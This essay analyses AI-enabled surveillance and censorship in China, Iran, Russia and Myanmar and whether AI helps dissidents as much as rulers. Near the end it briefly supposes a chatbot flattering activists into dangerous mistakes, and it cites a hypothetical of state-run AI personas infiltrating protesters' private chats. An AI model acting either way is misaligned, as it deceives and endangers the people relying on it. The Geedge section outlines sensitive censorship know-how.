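The police went furthest in Xinjiang, where the authorities have treated much of the Uyghur population as potential suspects. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that their predictive policing system, IJOP, links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously checks behaviour for supposed signs of instability. Human Rights Watch found that it draws on cameras, checkpoints, phone records and what officials learn on home visits. Officials sent most of the people it listed in one week of 2017 to internment camps, a far more severe measure than any in Xu's data.

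If Xinjiang became quieter afterwards, little of the change can be attributed to the software, because a state that interns a large share of a region's adults would suppress protest there even if it chose them at random. *AI-tocracy* can't settle the question, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang. IJOP mainly changed whom the police picked and how many suspects they could process in a week. People still had to make the visits, fill in the forms and run the camps.

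### Informers and beat police

Minxin Pei, who wrote *The Sentinel State* (2024), thinks surveillance across China depends on people in the same way. He told China Leadership Monitor that roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are informants of the most general kind.

AI surveillance allows China to manage with a secret police that is small for its population. East Germany's Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6 percent of the population. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) calculates that China would need 8.4 million officers to match that share, while its main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000.

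Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3 percent of what the informants report is "enemy intelligence", such as news of what a particular activist is planning. The rest is about events in society, which helps officials notice trouble before it grows. So the informants partly replace the free press that China lacks. They are also harder to evade than cameras or phone tracking, because a target can wear a mask or leave a phone at home but can't tell which taxi driver or shopkeeper reports to the police.

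The state also pays local agents to patrol "grids" of about 1,000 people each and report problems through an app. According to SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes*, these agents lose points and pay if they fail to carry out duties such as visiting people on watch lists and preventing collective action. This gives them an incentive to prevent protests, but also to avoid reporting any they failed to prevent.

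Pei's account and *AI-tocracy* can both be right, because facial recognition can reduce unrest by a useful amount even in a system that would collapse without informants. Pei may still underestimate the technology, because he based his account on local government yearbooks, which cover meetings and informants in far more detail than software. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech surveillance works, because the details are secret.

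Surveillance in China is expensive. The country already spent more on internal security than on its army in 2011, according to Xu. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the domestic security bill, and many are short of money. Pei argues that technology doesn't make surveillance cheaper, because networks break down and cameras need regular cleaning. The fall in police hiring suggests some saving, but the hiring data don't cover informants or grid agents.

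Watching people closely takes the most labor. Pei estimates that the two main watch lists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Doing that for everyone on the lists would take at least 36 million watchers. Pei thinks that a slump that doubled the number of people to watch could overwhelm the system. AI could greatly reduce the labor needed, since following ten million phones is not much harder for a computer than following five million.

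### What went wrong in 2022

Three events in 2022 tested the system, and they exposed different gaps in what the state knew.

Health Codes were phone apps that China introduced to control COVID-19. A green code let people travel and enter buildings, while a red one meant quarantine. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan saw their codes turn red as they tried to reach Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. The city's discipline inspectors later said that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and they punished five of those officials. Hundreds of depositors still protested in Zhengzhou in July.

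The officials who did this knew who the depositors were, what they wanted and where they were going. But Beijing seems to have had no warning from either the health system or the security system that local officials were using a disease-control tool to protect themselves from a banking scandal. Public outrage on social media exposed the misuse. The false codes also corrupted the data, since anyone using them to track the epidemic would have counted healthy depositors as infection risks. This was a failure to monitor officials, and AI that compared red codes with test results could have caught the misuse within hours.

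The White Paper protests began five months later. On 24 November a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed lockdown measures had helped trap the victims. People protested first in Ürümqi, in the most heavily watched region of the country, and then in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, and in other cities.

The government almost certainly knew that people were tired of lockdowns, but it didn't know how many would take to the streets once they saw others do it. Pei told Cheung that the system monitors known threats and can't predict unknown ones. Most of the students and residents who held up blank paper had probably never been on a watch list. *AI-tocracy* found that police AI reduced local unrest between 2014 and 2020. This doesn't contradict Pei's view, because few grievances in that period were as widely shared as the lockdowns,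 and the paper's data end before the protests.

Pei also attributes the slow response to the protests taking off on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai waited for instructions from Beijing while copycat protests spread. Better information would not have shortened this delay much, because the police could see the crowds but didn't have permission to decide how to respond.

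In October 2022 a man hung banners from a Beijing bridge to call for Xi's removal. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that the camera maker Dahua now sells software that detects banners and alerts police. The software should help police catch the next person who hangs a banner, but it probably won't help them catch a crowd holding sheets of office paper.

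On 7 December, less than two weeks after the protests, the government dropped most of its COVID-19 restrictions. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls such reversals "threshold whiplash", but a badly set threshold explains only part of this one. The virus was spreading faster than officials could contain it, and mass testing was draining local budgets, so the policy might have ended soon even without protests. The leadership also had data on the risks of ending it. Government figures showed that many people over 80 had not had a booster dose, yet the government reopened in winter before vaccinating them.

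Leaders seem to have lacked frank advice. Xi had identified himself with zero-covid, so an official who proposed an orderly exit in the spring would have been arguing with him. An AI system could have estimated the consequences of each option, but someone would have had to ask for the estimates and show them to him.

### LLMs in policing and censorship since 2025

Chinese police can now search video in ways that *AI-tocracy* could not have measured. Weber describes DeepSeek models that help officers search hundreds of thousands of cameras in real time for, say, a person in a green hoodie or a car that has done something unusual in the past week. The models can also suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs.

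This weakens one of Pei's objections to cameras. A mask defeats software that matches faces to photographs, but it may not defeat a model that can follow someone's jacket from one camera to the next until they take the mask off at home. The police can also now start from a description instead of a photograph, though they would still have to know that the person was worth following.

Cities are also using LLMs to handle complaints. In Hangzhou, a system called City Brain GPT answers residents' questions about administrative matters, and Weber reports that the authorities hope to respond to complaints before people become angry. If it works, it could have the opposite effect from the Golden Shield, by showing officials which services to fix instead of whom to arrest. An LLM could also find the same complaint in the informants' reports from forty counties.

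Chinese developers have also used foreign models to build surveillance tools. In a 2025 report on what it called "Operation Peer Review", OpenAI described accounts that used ChatGPT to work on software for monitoring social media. By March 2026, censors were also relying on AI for a first scan of posts, as Law described.

These accounts describe what the systems can do or what their makers want them to do. Nobody has measured whether the systems have reduced unrest. Repeating the *AI-tocracy* study for LLMs will be harder than the original study because the government now lets the public see only recent procurement contracts.

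## What happened in Iran, Russia and the countries that bought surveillance systems?

China is the only autocracy with enough computing power and data to build a full surveillance system by itself, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Other autocracies buy parts of their systems abroad, often from China or Russia. Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from leaks, court cases and interviews. This evidence can show that police used a camera to find someone, but not how many protests there would have been without the cameras.

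### Iran's dress-code cameras and the 2026 uprising

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to find women who broke the law on covering their hair and bodies. The Insider describes a largely automatic process in which software spots a woman with an uncovered head in a car, a shopping centre or the street, and identifies her using the national biometric passport database. The system then fines her, blocks her bank account or summons her to court, without direct police involvement.

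This is easy for a surveillance system because the offence is visible and the state doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. Remote fines also avoid street arrests, which had proved dangerous for the regime. The 2022 protests began after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police.

Women kept defying the law anyway. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* counts this as a failure of the cameras, though nobody knows how many more women would have uncovered their heads without them. Remote punishment does have a weakness that arrests lack, because a woman who is fined rather than arrested stays on the street with her hair uncovered, where passers-by can see her disobeying. If enough women go uncovered, the public learns almost as much as the state about how common disobedience is.

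The state gained a list of names. The list was probably a poor guide to who would join a revolt, because it left out men and included women who disliked the headscarf but would never have risked being shot.

Protests broke out in Iran in late December 2025 and became the largest since 1979, with millions in the streets across all 31 provinces. In January, security forces killed thousands of protesters in two days, according to Ilves (2026) in *After Six Months*, an Arabic-language newsletter. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* attributes the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, not to technology. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the killings "occurred on a massive scale in all provinces" and that the government had committed crimes against humanity, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026).

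Nobody knows how many people died. By late February 2026, published estimates ranged from 3,000 to 36,500. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* says the toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", which is near the top of that range. Counts of verified deaths have tended to rise as investigations continued. Human rights groups had confirmed the identities of 118 dead children by late January, and the UN mission's September report put the number of child victims at at least 221. The lowest estimates are therefore probably too low, but the rising counts don't show that the highest are right.

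Even a perfect record of who was in the streets would have been of limited use at the time. Iran had arrested about 42,500 people by late January, or roughly one in fifty protesters if two million had taken part. Lian's point that seeing more does not ensure enforcement applies especially when there are millions of offenders.

The cameras may have helped in ways that outsiders can't see, for instance by leading the police to organisers before the crowds formed. The regime also shut down the internet. But neither cameras nor a shutdown could have cleared the streets if the security forces had refused to fire. The cameras' effect afterwards is even harder to judge, because Iran was soon at war with the United States. Ali Khamenei's rule ended on 28 February and his son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. People may have stayed at home after that because of the massacre, the war or the dozens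 of prisoners sentenced to death, as well as the cameras.

### Faces in the Moscow metro

Moscow introduced a facial-recognition system called Sfera in its metro as a modern way for passengers to pay, but the police soon used it for other purposes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that Sfera draws on passport records and the databases of public services and local administrations. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests.

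Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of large public holidays, when they had not yet done anything. To make these arrests, police need to know only who has protested before and where they are now. Metro stations are a good place to find them because passengers walk past fixed cameras there on most working days.

Preventive detention also eases the calibration dilemma. Suppose the police have a list of 500 past protesters, ten of whom would organise a protest on a particular holiday. If the police hold all 500 for a day, they don't have to work out which ten are the organisers. They detain 490 people needlessly, compared with about 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example of searching a million people. But they will miss anyone who is protesting for the first time.

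A person can get onto such a list without being part of a movement. Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in 2019, and the police identified him through the metro's surveillance system. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, finding that the use of facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violated his right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court in September 2022, but the court could still hear the case because Glukhin had complained before then. The judgment is a precedent for countries still under the court, but it probably changed little in Moscow, where a 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services from its restrictions.

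Most of Russia is far behind the Moscow metro in AI surveillance. The government plans a single national platform for video surveillance, but The Insider reports that only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million cameras, still roughly a million, were connected to AI by May 2026.

An attempt to forecast protest went worse. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, hired a Kazan company called Mikord to build a system named "Spider". Its AI agent was supposed to read Russian and foreign media, combine the results with the FSB's secret files, pick out activists and opposition figures, and predict protest moods early. Mikord had won large state contracts through its ties to former senior officials. Its developers could not get the public and secret halves of the system to work together, and officers on duty still write the daily summaries themselves.

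The FSB's Spider project failed before anyone could check a forecast, so it doesn't show whether AI can predict unrest in addition to recognising faces. Its failure is better evidence about how Russia chooses contractors. Current LLMs can certainly do the reading that Spider was meant to do.

The cameras alone also can't explain much of why there is so little protest in Russia. Fewer than 150 known detentions is few for a city of about 13 million people. The state also imprisoned the best-known opposition leader, many critics left the country after the invasion of Ukraine, and Putin may be about as popular as the polls suggest. Sania and colleagues describe how the police used Sfera but don't estimate how many protests it prevented.

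### Finding protesters afterwards

When a crowd is too big to arrest on the day, the police may still be able to arrest its members over several years. Belarus used AI to search photographs and video of its 2020 and 2021 protests, and could identify people even when the footage was blurred or their faces were partly covered. According to The Insider, some protesters went to prison years after they marched. Turkey's security services compared street footage with social media profiles during protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists.

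Joining a march becomes riskier when the police can use footage to arrest people later. Suppose 100,000 people march and the police can arrest 1,000 of them that day, so each marcher faces a 1 percent risk of arrest. If the police then use the footage to arrest another 10,000 over the next three years, the risk rises to 11 percent, provided the government stays in power. Some people who would have marched at a 1 percent risk will stay at home.

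The same footage could make a large protest harder to end. People who know that cameras have already recorded them gain less by going home, because they can be sure of avoiding a later arrest only if the government falls. It is unclear whether this effect is ever strong enough to matter. Belarus's government survived, so its opponents learned only that losing is dangerous.

### What Geedge Networks sold

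In September 2025 hackers published more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells systems for censoring and monitoring the internet. Its founder, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, which blocks much of the foreign internet in China. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed more than 100,000 of the leaked documents, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one other country it could not identify.

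The files on Myanmar are detailed enough to show how the main product works. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) describes these steps:

1. Equipment in an internet provider's data centre copies all the traffic passing through it.
2. Software inspects the copy and works out which website or app each connection belongs to. If it can't decrypt a connection, it records information about the connection instead of its contents.
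3. The results go to two command centres, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw.
4. Officials there write rules that block an app or website across all the providers.

AI mostly helps with sorting. According to Law's summary of InterSecLab's findings, it looks for patterns and anomalies, scores people's behaviour, and flags some users or traffic as suspicious. Human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do next. The buyer therefore has to supply the analysts and deal with the calibration dilemma itself.

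InterSecLab's report, as quoted by OSnews, also lists tracking phones in real time, analysing traffic in an area during a protest, and giving individual users reputation scores. Security agencies can search for people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's activity from the local provider, and write new rules based on the results, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. But VPN use is a weak sign of rebellion in a country like Myanmar, where the authorities have blocked Facebook and people may use a VPN just to see their relatives' photographs.

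The blocking seems to work reasonably well. Lantern (2025) cites measurements showing that access to Psiphon, a tool for evading censorship, was "highly limited" in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) tested 6.9 million web addresses extracted from the leak from inside several countries, and found 3,131 blocked in Myanmar and 113,796 in Pakistan. These tests don't show whose equipment did the blocking, and Algeria, which is not a known customer, blocked 299 of the same addresses.

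Geedge's customers were already censors, and the Jamestown Foundation notes that they had long records of surveillance. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced the Western supplier Sandvine, which left in 2023 under US sanctions, and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's hardware. If Pakistan's government became more secure afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much Geedge had contributed.

### Arrests at Myanmar's checkpoints

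Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021 and has been fighting armed resistance since. By 2024 it had Geedge equipment in 26 data centres belonging to 13 providers, which gave it access to the traffic of 33.4 million users. Justice For Myanmar argues that this helps the junta find, arrest and kill its opponents.

The arrests the group describes had other origins, though. The junta held nearly 1,500 people at some point between 2022 and 2024 over anti-junta content on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, much of it public. It executed two pro-democracy activists after Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran one of the national networks at the time, handed over phone data. The leaked files show what Geedge's system could do, but not how often the junta has used it to catch people.

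Better evidence that the junta uses surveillance against opponents comes from a different system, which checks travellers against a national database. The junta has digitised records on about 52 million people, nearly the whole population, and marks those it wants to arrest. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) reports that police at checkpoints in Mandalay Region used the system to arrest 1,657 people between 7 March and 21 May 2025. Some were common criminals and others alleged deserters from the army and police. At checkpoints elsewhere, police arrested two women and a man wanted for "financing terrorism", an accusation the junta makes against people who support the resistance. BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* describes an official order confirming that the targets include "revolutionary activists".

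It is unclear whether these arrests required any AI. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* says that the system combines AI with facial recognition and can identify people from their faces alone. But Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were checking personal details against the database by hand. A policeman with a tablet and a list of wanted people could have made all of these arrests, much as China used its Golden Shield to catch petitioners at ticket offices.

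The people who run the system also weaken it. One bus passenger learned that a policeman had checked only young people from areas where the resistance was strong, because checking everyone would have taken too long. Brokers sell look-ups in the database through contacts in the government. A teacher who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, in which public employees stopped working for the junta, paid about $16 for a look-up and found that the database had no record of his involvement.

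Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* (2026) reports that enforcement concentrates on about 50,000 people with links to the opposition, and that the authorities still rely heavily on human intelligence and watchlists compiled by hand. The article argues that selective arrests make people cautious well before the surveillance system is complete. That is plausible, but the junta's air strikes and torture frighten people too, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the arrests.

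### Comparing the cases

In Moscow, Minsk and Mandalay, surveillance worked most clearly against people the state could already name or had on film. In Iran, where millions of people acted at once, the regime resorted to shooting people. This fits the earlier argument that AI is much better at finding a known person than at predicting what a crowd will do.

The way researchers get their evidence may explain part of the pattern. Journalists can trace an arrest through a name, a family and sometimes a court case, but they have nothing to find when a protest never happens because its organiser noticed a camera. The studies of Chinese prefectures and cities found less unrest where there was more facial recognition, and something similar could be true in Moscow without appearing in any account of Sfera. The cases are therefore decent evidence that cameras can't stop a nationwide uprising that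 has already begun, but weak evidence about how many smaller protests they prevent.

These cases are also weaker evidence for the importance of obedient soldiers than they appear. Iran's security forces fired on the crowds, and the regime survived. The governments of Russia, Belarus and Myanmar also survived, and none of the four faced disobedience from most of its armed forces. To learn how much obedience matters, we would need a case in which a ruler had similar cameras but his army changed sides. Ceauşescu's army changed sides, but he had no AI. The conclusion that survival in a crisis depends on armed men rests mainly on older revolutions and on the fact that cameras can't physically remove crowds from the streets.

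Surveillance and force are harder to separate in Myanmar. The checkpoint arrests included alleged deserters, and a soldier who wants to leave has to travel past those checkpoints. Surveillance may therefore protect a ruler by making it harder for his troops to desert, even if it does little against a crowd. Frontier Myanmar notes that an accurate population register would also help the junta enforce conscription.

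Countries that become well known for their surveillance are a poor sample of the countries that have it. Suppose 40 autocracies install facial recognition. In 30 of them it deters every large protest, and in the other 10 it fails and large protests break out. Foreign journalists write about the 10, so a reader who looks only at the famous cases sees only failures. Readers could also overestimate surveillance, since activists and companies that sell cameras both have reasons to describe the systems as powerful.

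Sania and colleagues compared six surveillance systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that enable repression to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Police in several countries had linked databases built for other purposes, and rules meant to prevent abuse were often easy to ignore. The comparison helps explain how a metro payment system came to be used to arrest protesters. However, it is qualitative and doesn't measure protest or how long governments last. It also includes only systems with enough public documentation in English, which favours controversial ones.

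A statistical comparison of many countries would face the same difficulty as the research on China, because governments buy surveillance when they expect trouble. A fair test would follow similar governments before and after some of them bought a system. It would require the date each system started running, not just the contract date. The Geedge files contain some of those start dates.

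## Does AI help opponents as much as rulers?

An autocrat's opponents also lack information they need, such as which officials are stealing, how many people would join a protest, and whether the police would fire on it. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth recounts an example from Serbia in 2000. Activists protesting against Slobodan Milošević's attempt to steal an election had obtained police walkie-talkies. They heard the order to fire, saw the police pretend not to hear it, and realised that they had won.

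Over the past 125 years, movements that relied mainly on protests, strikes and boycotts succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. But Chenoweth's data show that their success rate has fallen, and especially fast in the last decade. Chenoweth thinks rulers have worked out how movements win. For example, they split up their security forces so that if one part defects, the rest may not. Many activists hope AI will help them catch up.

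### What opponents have done with AI

Much of the help AI gives opponents is with office work. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), dissidents with AI agents can produce in hours what used to take weeks, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. The foundation runs the training described in the report, and the report's main example, a Turkish group with twenty employees, is imaginary. In *AI for Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026) report that organisers who had used chatbots to contact supporters were surprised by how many people responded well, even when they knew they weren't talking to a human. Chenoweth also expects AI translation to help movements in different countries learn from one another, but there is little evidence of this so far.

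AI has also helped people investigate those in power. In 2018 a group wrote an algorithm to search a vast amount of camera footage from Russian polling stations. It learned how people normally move when they put a ballot in the box, then picked out unusual movements. The group found hundreds of cases of people stuffing boxes with pre-marked ballots. In Brazil, a democracy, activists built a program called Rosie that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament, according to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026). Margaret Roberts told Truex that AI could do some of the work of the civil-society groups China has largely crushed, such as searching government documents for evidence to use in court against a local government.

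These investigations need records that the public can see. A government can stop publishing them, as China did with its older procurement contracts. It can also ignore the findings if it controls the courts.

The best-known use of AI to protect people comes from Venezuela. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, the government arrested protesters and journalists. By mid-August it had detained nine journalists and charged four with terrorism, according to Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024). Connectas, a Colombia-based journalism organisation, began publishing news from about a dozen independent Venezuelan outlets through two AI presenters, El Pana ("friend") and La Chama ("the girl"). Its director, Carlos Huertas, said that "being on camera is no longer so sensible" (quoted in The Week's *How AI is offering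 journalists protection from persecution in Venezuela*).

An AI presenter hides a journalist's face, but someone still has to phone the witnesses and check the story, and the police can look for that person. Governments use AI presenters too. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024) reports that campaigns sponsored by the Venezuelan government had used them to spread fake news a year earlier. Russia's RT also uses them. RT gets presenters who can't protest on air, but the benefit to Connectas is probably greater, because the police can't arrest an AI presenter and journalists were facing terrorism charges.

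Belarusian activists used the same advantage in the February 2024 parliamentary elections, when they put forward an AI candidate to draw attention to the dangers a real opposition candidate would face (Cevallos 2025, *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*).

### What AI contributed in Nepal

In September 2025, young protesters in Nepal brought down a government in two days, and people often cite them as proof of what technology can do for a movement. The case is a good test of what AI adds to organising, but it provides little evidence about defeating a surveillance state, because Nepal is a republic with contested elections.

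On 4 September the government banned more than two dozen social media platforms. VPN downloads rose by 8,000 percent within days, according to Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*. Working largely on Discord, a group-chat service popular with video gamers, protesters planned a march for 8 September. Police shot and killed 19 people that day. One organiser said in Open Magazine's *Dissent is Digital* (2025) that his Discord group had about 2,000 members before the march and 40,000 that night. The next day crowds burned parliament and the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The group grew to about 100,000 members, who debated and voted on who should lead an interim government. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office within days.

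AI had a small part in this. Ayush Basyal, who helped organise the march, said his team had tested memes on ChatGPT and Perplexity, another chatbot, to see which might catch on. Some of the posters calling people to the protests used AI-generated images, according to Onlinekhabar. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, judged 34 percent of the profiles it sampled on X to be fake, though fake accounts don't necessarily use AI. Satyal reports that Cyabra found real users behind most of the protest activity.

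The organisers would have had to choose their slogans by asking friends if they hadn't had AI, and they would have struggled to reach one another without Discord and VPNs. The ban probably mattered more than any tool, because it angered families with relatives abroad and small businesses that sold through social media. The killings then brought people of all ages into the protests.

AI might have helped the government more. Some police officers' children had tried to warn their parents that a large crowd was coming, but the authorities seem to have expected another small protest. Oli reportedly asked, "What is this thing called Discord?" The organisers had widely shared the codes for joining their groups, so the government could have used an LLM to read the discussions and find the date, the meeting point and the rough number of people. Other governments can learn from his mistake. In March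 2026, Oli's own supporters shared ChatGPT images of a rally of more than 500,000 people. The police put the real crowd at under 5,000, according to Dawn.

### Do people want uncensored information?

Chatbots could also help opponents by telling people what the state hides, but only if people ask. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested whether people would seek out censored information online. Between 2015 and 2017, the two economists gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to an uncensored internet. Fewer than 5 percent of the students who got no further encouragement used it to read foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*.

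Over four months, other students also received newsletters about foreign websites, and then small payments for answering news quizzes. Their reading of the *New York Times* in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. By the end, 23 percent of these students were paying for access themselves, according to Lantern's summary of the paper. They also trusted the government less and were 64 percent more likely to plan to study abroad.

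The students had undervalued the information until they saw it, and they didn't spread it far. A student who read foreign news raised a roommate's chance of knowing about a censored event by 12.7 percentage points. If 50 students out of 1,000 read foreign news and each had three roommates who didn't, about 19 more students would learn of a given event. Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many people had uncensored access.

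Chatbots might change this, because users don't have to look for news. Someone who asks whether to buy a flat could learn from the answer that buyers elsewhere have protested about unfinished buildings. David Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", and a chatbot can do some of that without being asked. People might also get around a block to use a good chatbot for homework or programming, then come across politics by accident.

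The effect would be weaker if domestic chatbots were good enough for homework, since few people would then bother with a foreign one. Better answers alone may not help much either. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did, so the gain would have to come from reaching people who would never have searched.

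Users can also take the censorship out of a Chinese model. Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Jennifer Pan told Truex that anyone with the weights can retrain or edit the model to offset its political restrictions. Most people would never do this, but one person who did could share the modified model with thousands of others.

### How rulers can respond

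The bluntest response is to shut down the internet, which also cuts off access to any AI that runs in a distant data centre. Myanmar's junta did this selectively after the 2021 coup. Chenoweth says it shut down the internet to stop people from organising, restored it after doing something horrific to an activist so that the news would spread, and shut it down again before anyone could organise a response. Iran also cut the internet during its uprising. Shutdowns hurt businesses and the government's own services, so they are hard to sustain.

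Licensing is an easier way for a government to control chatbots. China blocks foreign chatbots and makes domestic companies responsible for what their own chatbots produce, and Pan says the regulator regularly reports the corrections it has ordered. When most people get their answers from a few models, a government has only a few companies to control, which Roberts compares to the era of a few television channels.

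Governments can also use AI to infiltrate the opposition's conversations. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up months of ordinary posts and then get into the private chat groups where protesters plan. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that all the technology in it already exists. East Germany had one secret police employee or informant for about every 60 people. An AI informant would need no salary and could take part in thousands of chats, though it couldn't attend meetings in person.

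Finally, a government can flood discussion with its own material, as China has done for years to distract people in a crisis. AI makes this almost free. During the protests after Myanmar's coup, automated accounts harassed activists and filled social media with praise for the junta, according to Cevallos. Pan doubts that more propaganda will persuade many more people, because their attention is limited and they already discount much of what they see. But flooding can work without persuading anyone, by making it hard to tell how many real people are angry.

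### Why help for both sides can favour the ruler

Even if AI helped both sides equally, it might change the balance between them. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models a contest in which better technology makes both sides' work easier. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other ways of stopping opponents before they can organise. At the same time, the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising.

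In their worked example, r is also the probability that the government stops the opposition at the start. If the government fails, p is the probability that the opposition brings it down. The government therefore falls with probability p(1 − r). Effort lowers the government's payoff by r²/2t and the opposition's by p²/2t, where t is the level of technology.

Each side does the best it can given what it expects from the other. The government sets r = tp, so it represses more when it expects more organising. The opposition sets p = t(1 − r), so it organises less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²).

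The table applies their formulas at five levels of technology. The last two columns come from versions of the model in which technology lowers only one side's costs.

| Technology (t) | Chance the government stops the opposition early, if technology helps both | Chance it falls, if technology helps both | Chance it falls, if technology helps only opponents | Chance it falls, if technology helps only the government |
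| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6% | 22% | 16% | 64% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 32% | 23% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 8% | 22% | 11% |
| 4 | 94% | 1% | 16% | 4% |

When technology helps both sides, early advances endanger the government and later ones protect it. The opposition's effort matters only if the opposition gets past the first stage, which it rarely does at high levels of technology. Technology that helps only opponents also stops endangering the government beyond a certain point, because the government responds with more repression. The extra repression is expensive and still leaves the government worse off, so it would rather block the technology.

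The turning point of 0.58 depends on the cost formulas in the example, and nobody knows what value of t corresponds to current AI. The more general result is that preventive repression rises whichever side the technology helps.

However, the model assumes that more repression always makes it harder to organise. Nepal's ban instead gave people who had never organised anything a reason to start. The model also assumes that the opposition is already a group before the contest begins, but much of Nepal's crowd came together in four days.

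Dragu and Lupu would reply that cases like Nepal are misleading. Studying only movements that reached the streets understates how much technology helps rulers, because movements that rulers stopped early leave little to study. In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) they point to Egypt, where activists used social media to help bring down Hosni Mubarak in 2011. His eventual successor, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, built up far more online surveillance, and Egypt had seen no comparable protest movement in the ten years before they wrote. They suggest that surveillance only partly explains this.

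### Who gains more from extra help?

The most optimistic activists argue that AI helps the weaker side more. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation says in *HRF's Alex Gladstein Discusses AI and the Future of Human Rights* that Putin already has armies, banks, lawyers and design firms, while ordinary people have none of them. An AI agent that can do a lawyer's or designer's work therefore changes much more for a dissident than for Putin.

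Suppose five activists face a security service of 1,000 people, and AI agents do the work of 45 more activists and 1,000 more officers. Counting the agents, the state's advantage falls from 200 to 1 to 40 to 1. The equivalent of 50 investigators may be enough to expose a minister's secret bank accounts, however many officers the state has, but the activists still have only five people to hold a public square.

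So Gladstein's argument works best for tasks that need only knowledge. Reading every message in a country also requires access to telephone networks, which a state can demand by law but a dissident can't, and arresting people requires force. Rulers are limited too because, as Lian argues, they still need people to act on what AI finds. But a ruler usually starts with a police force, while a movement has to persuade people to join.

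AI may help opponents least with persuading people to join them or to stop cooperating with the ruler. Chenoweth finds that movements tend to win when people from all walks of life take part and when police, officials or business leaders stop cooperating. Some participants in the workshop that Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian describe worried that AI could weaken the personal ties that make this possible. New members often learn to organise by doing dull jobs such as making calls and lists, and a movement that automates those jobs may train fewer organisers. Activists could also get bad advice from a chatbot that flatters them, when a mistake can get them killed. Even a chatbot that didn't flatter them would have been trained on the past 125 years of protest, including tactics that rulers have since learned to defeat.

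Nobody has settled with data whether AI helps opponents as much as rulers. As of April 2026, Chenoweth and colleagues were still planning to run a rigorous test that autumn and winter of whether AI tools help movements.

### Access, privacy and timing

How much opponents gain will probably depend on a few practical matters, including whether they can use good models. American companies can cut off foreign users, as the brief ban on Fable showed, and some movements can't afford the best agents. The Human Rights Foundation argues that the newest models don't make agents much better for this kind of work, and that the latest downloadable ones are all an activist needs. That is plausible for drafting reports and searching documents, where being a few months behind hardly matters, but less so for defending phones against a state's hackers, who may have the newest model.

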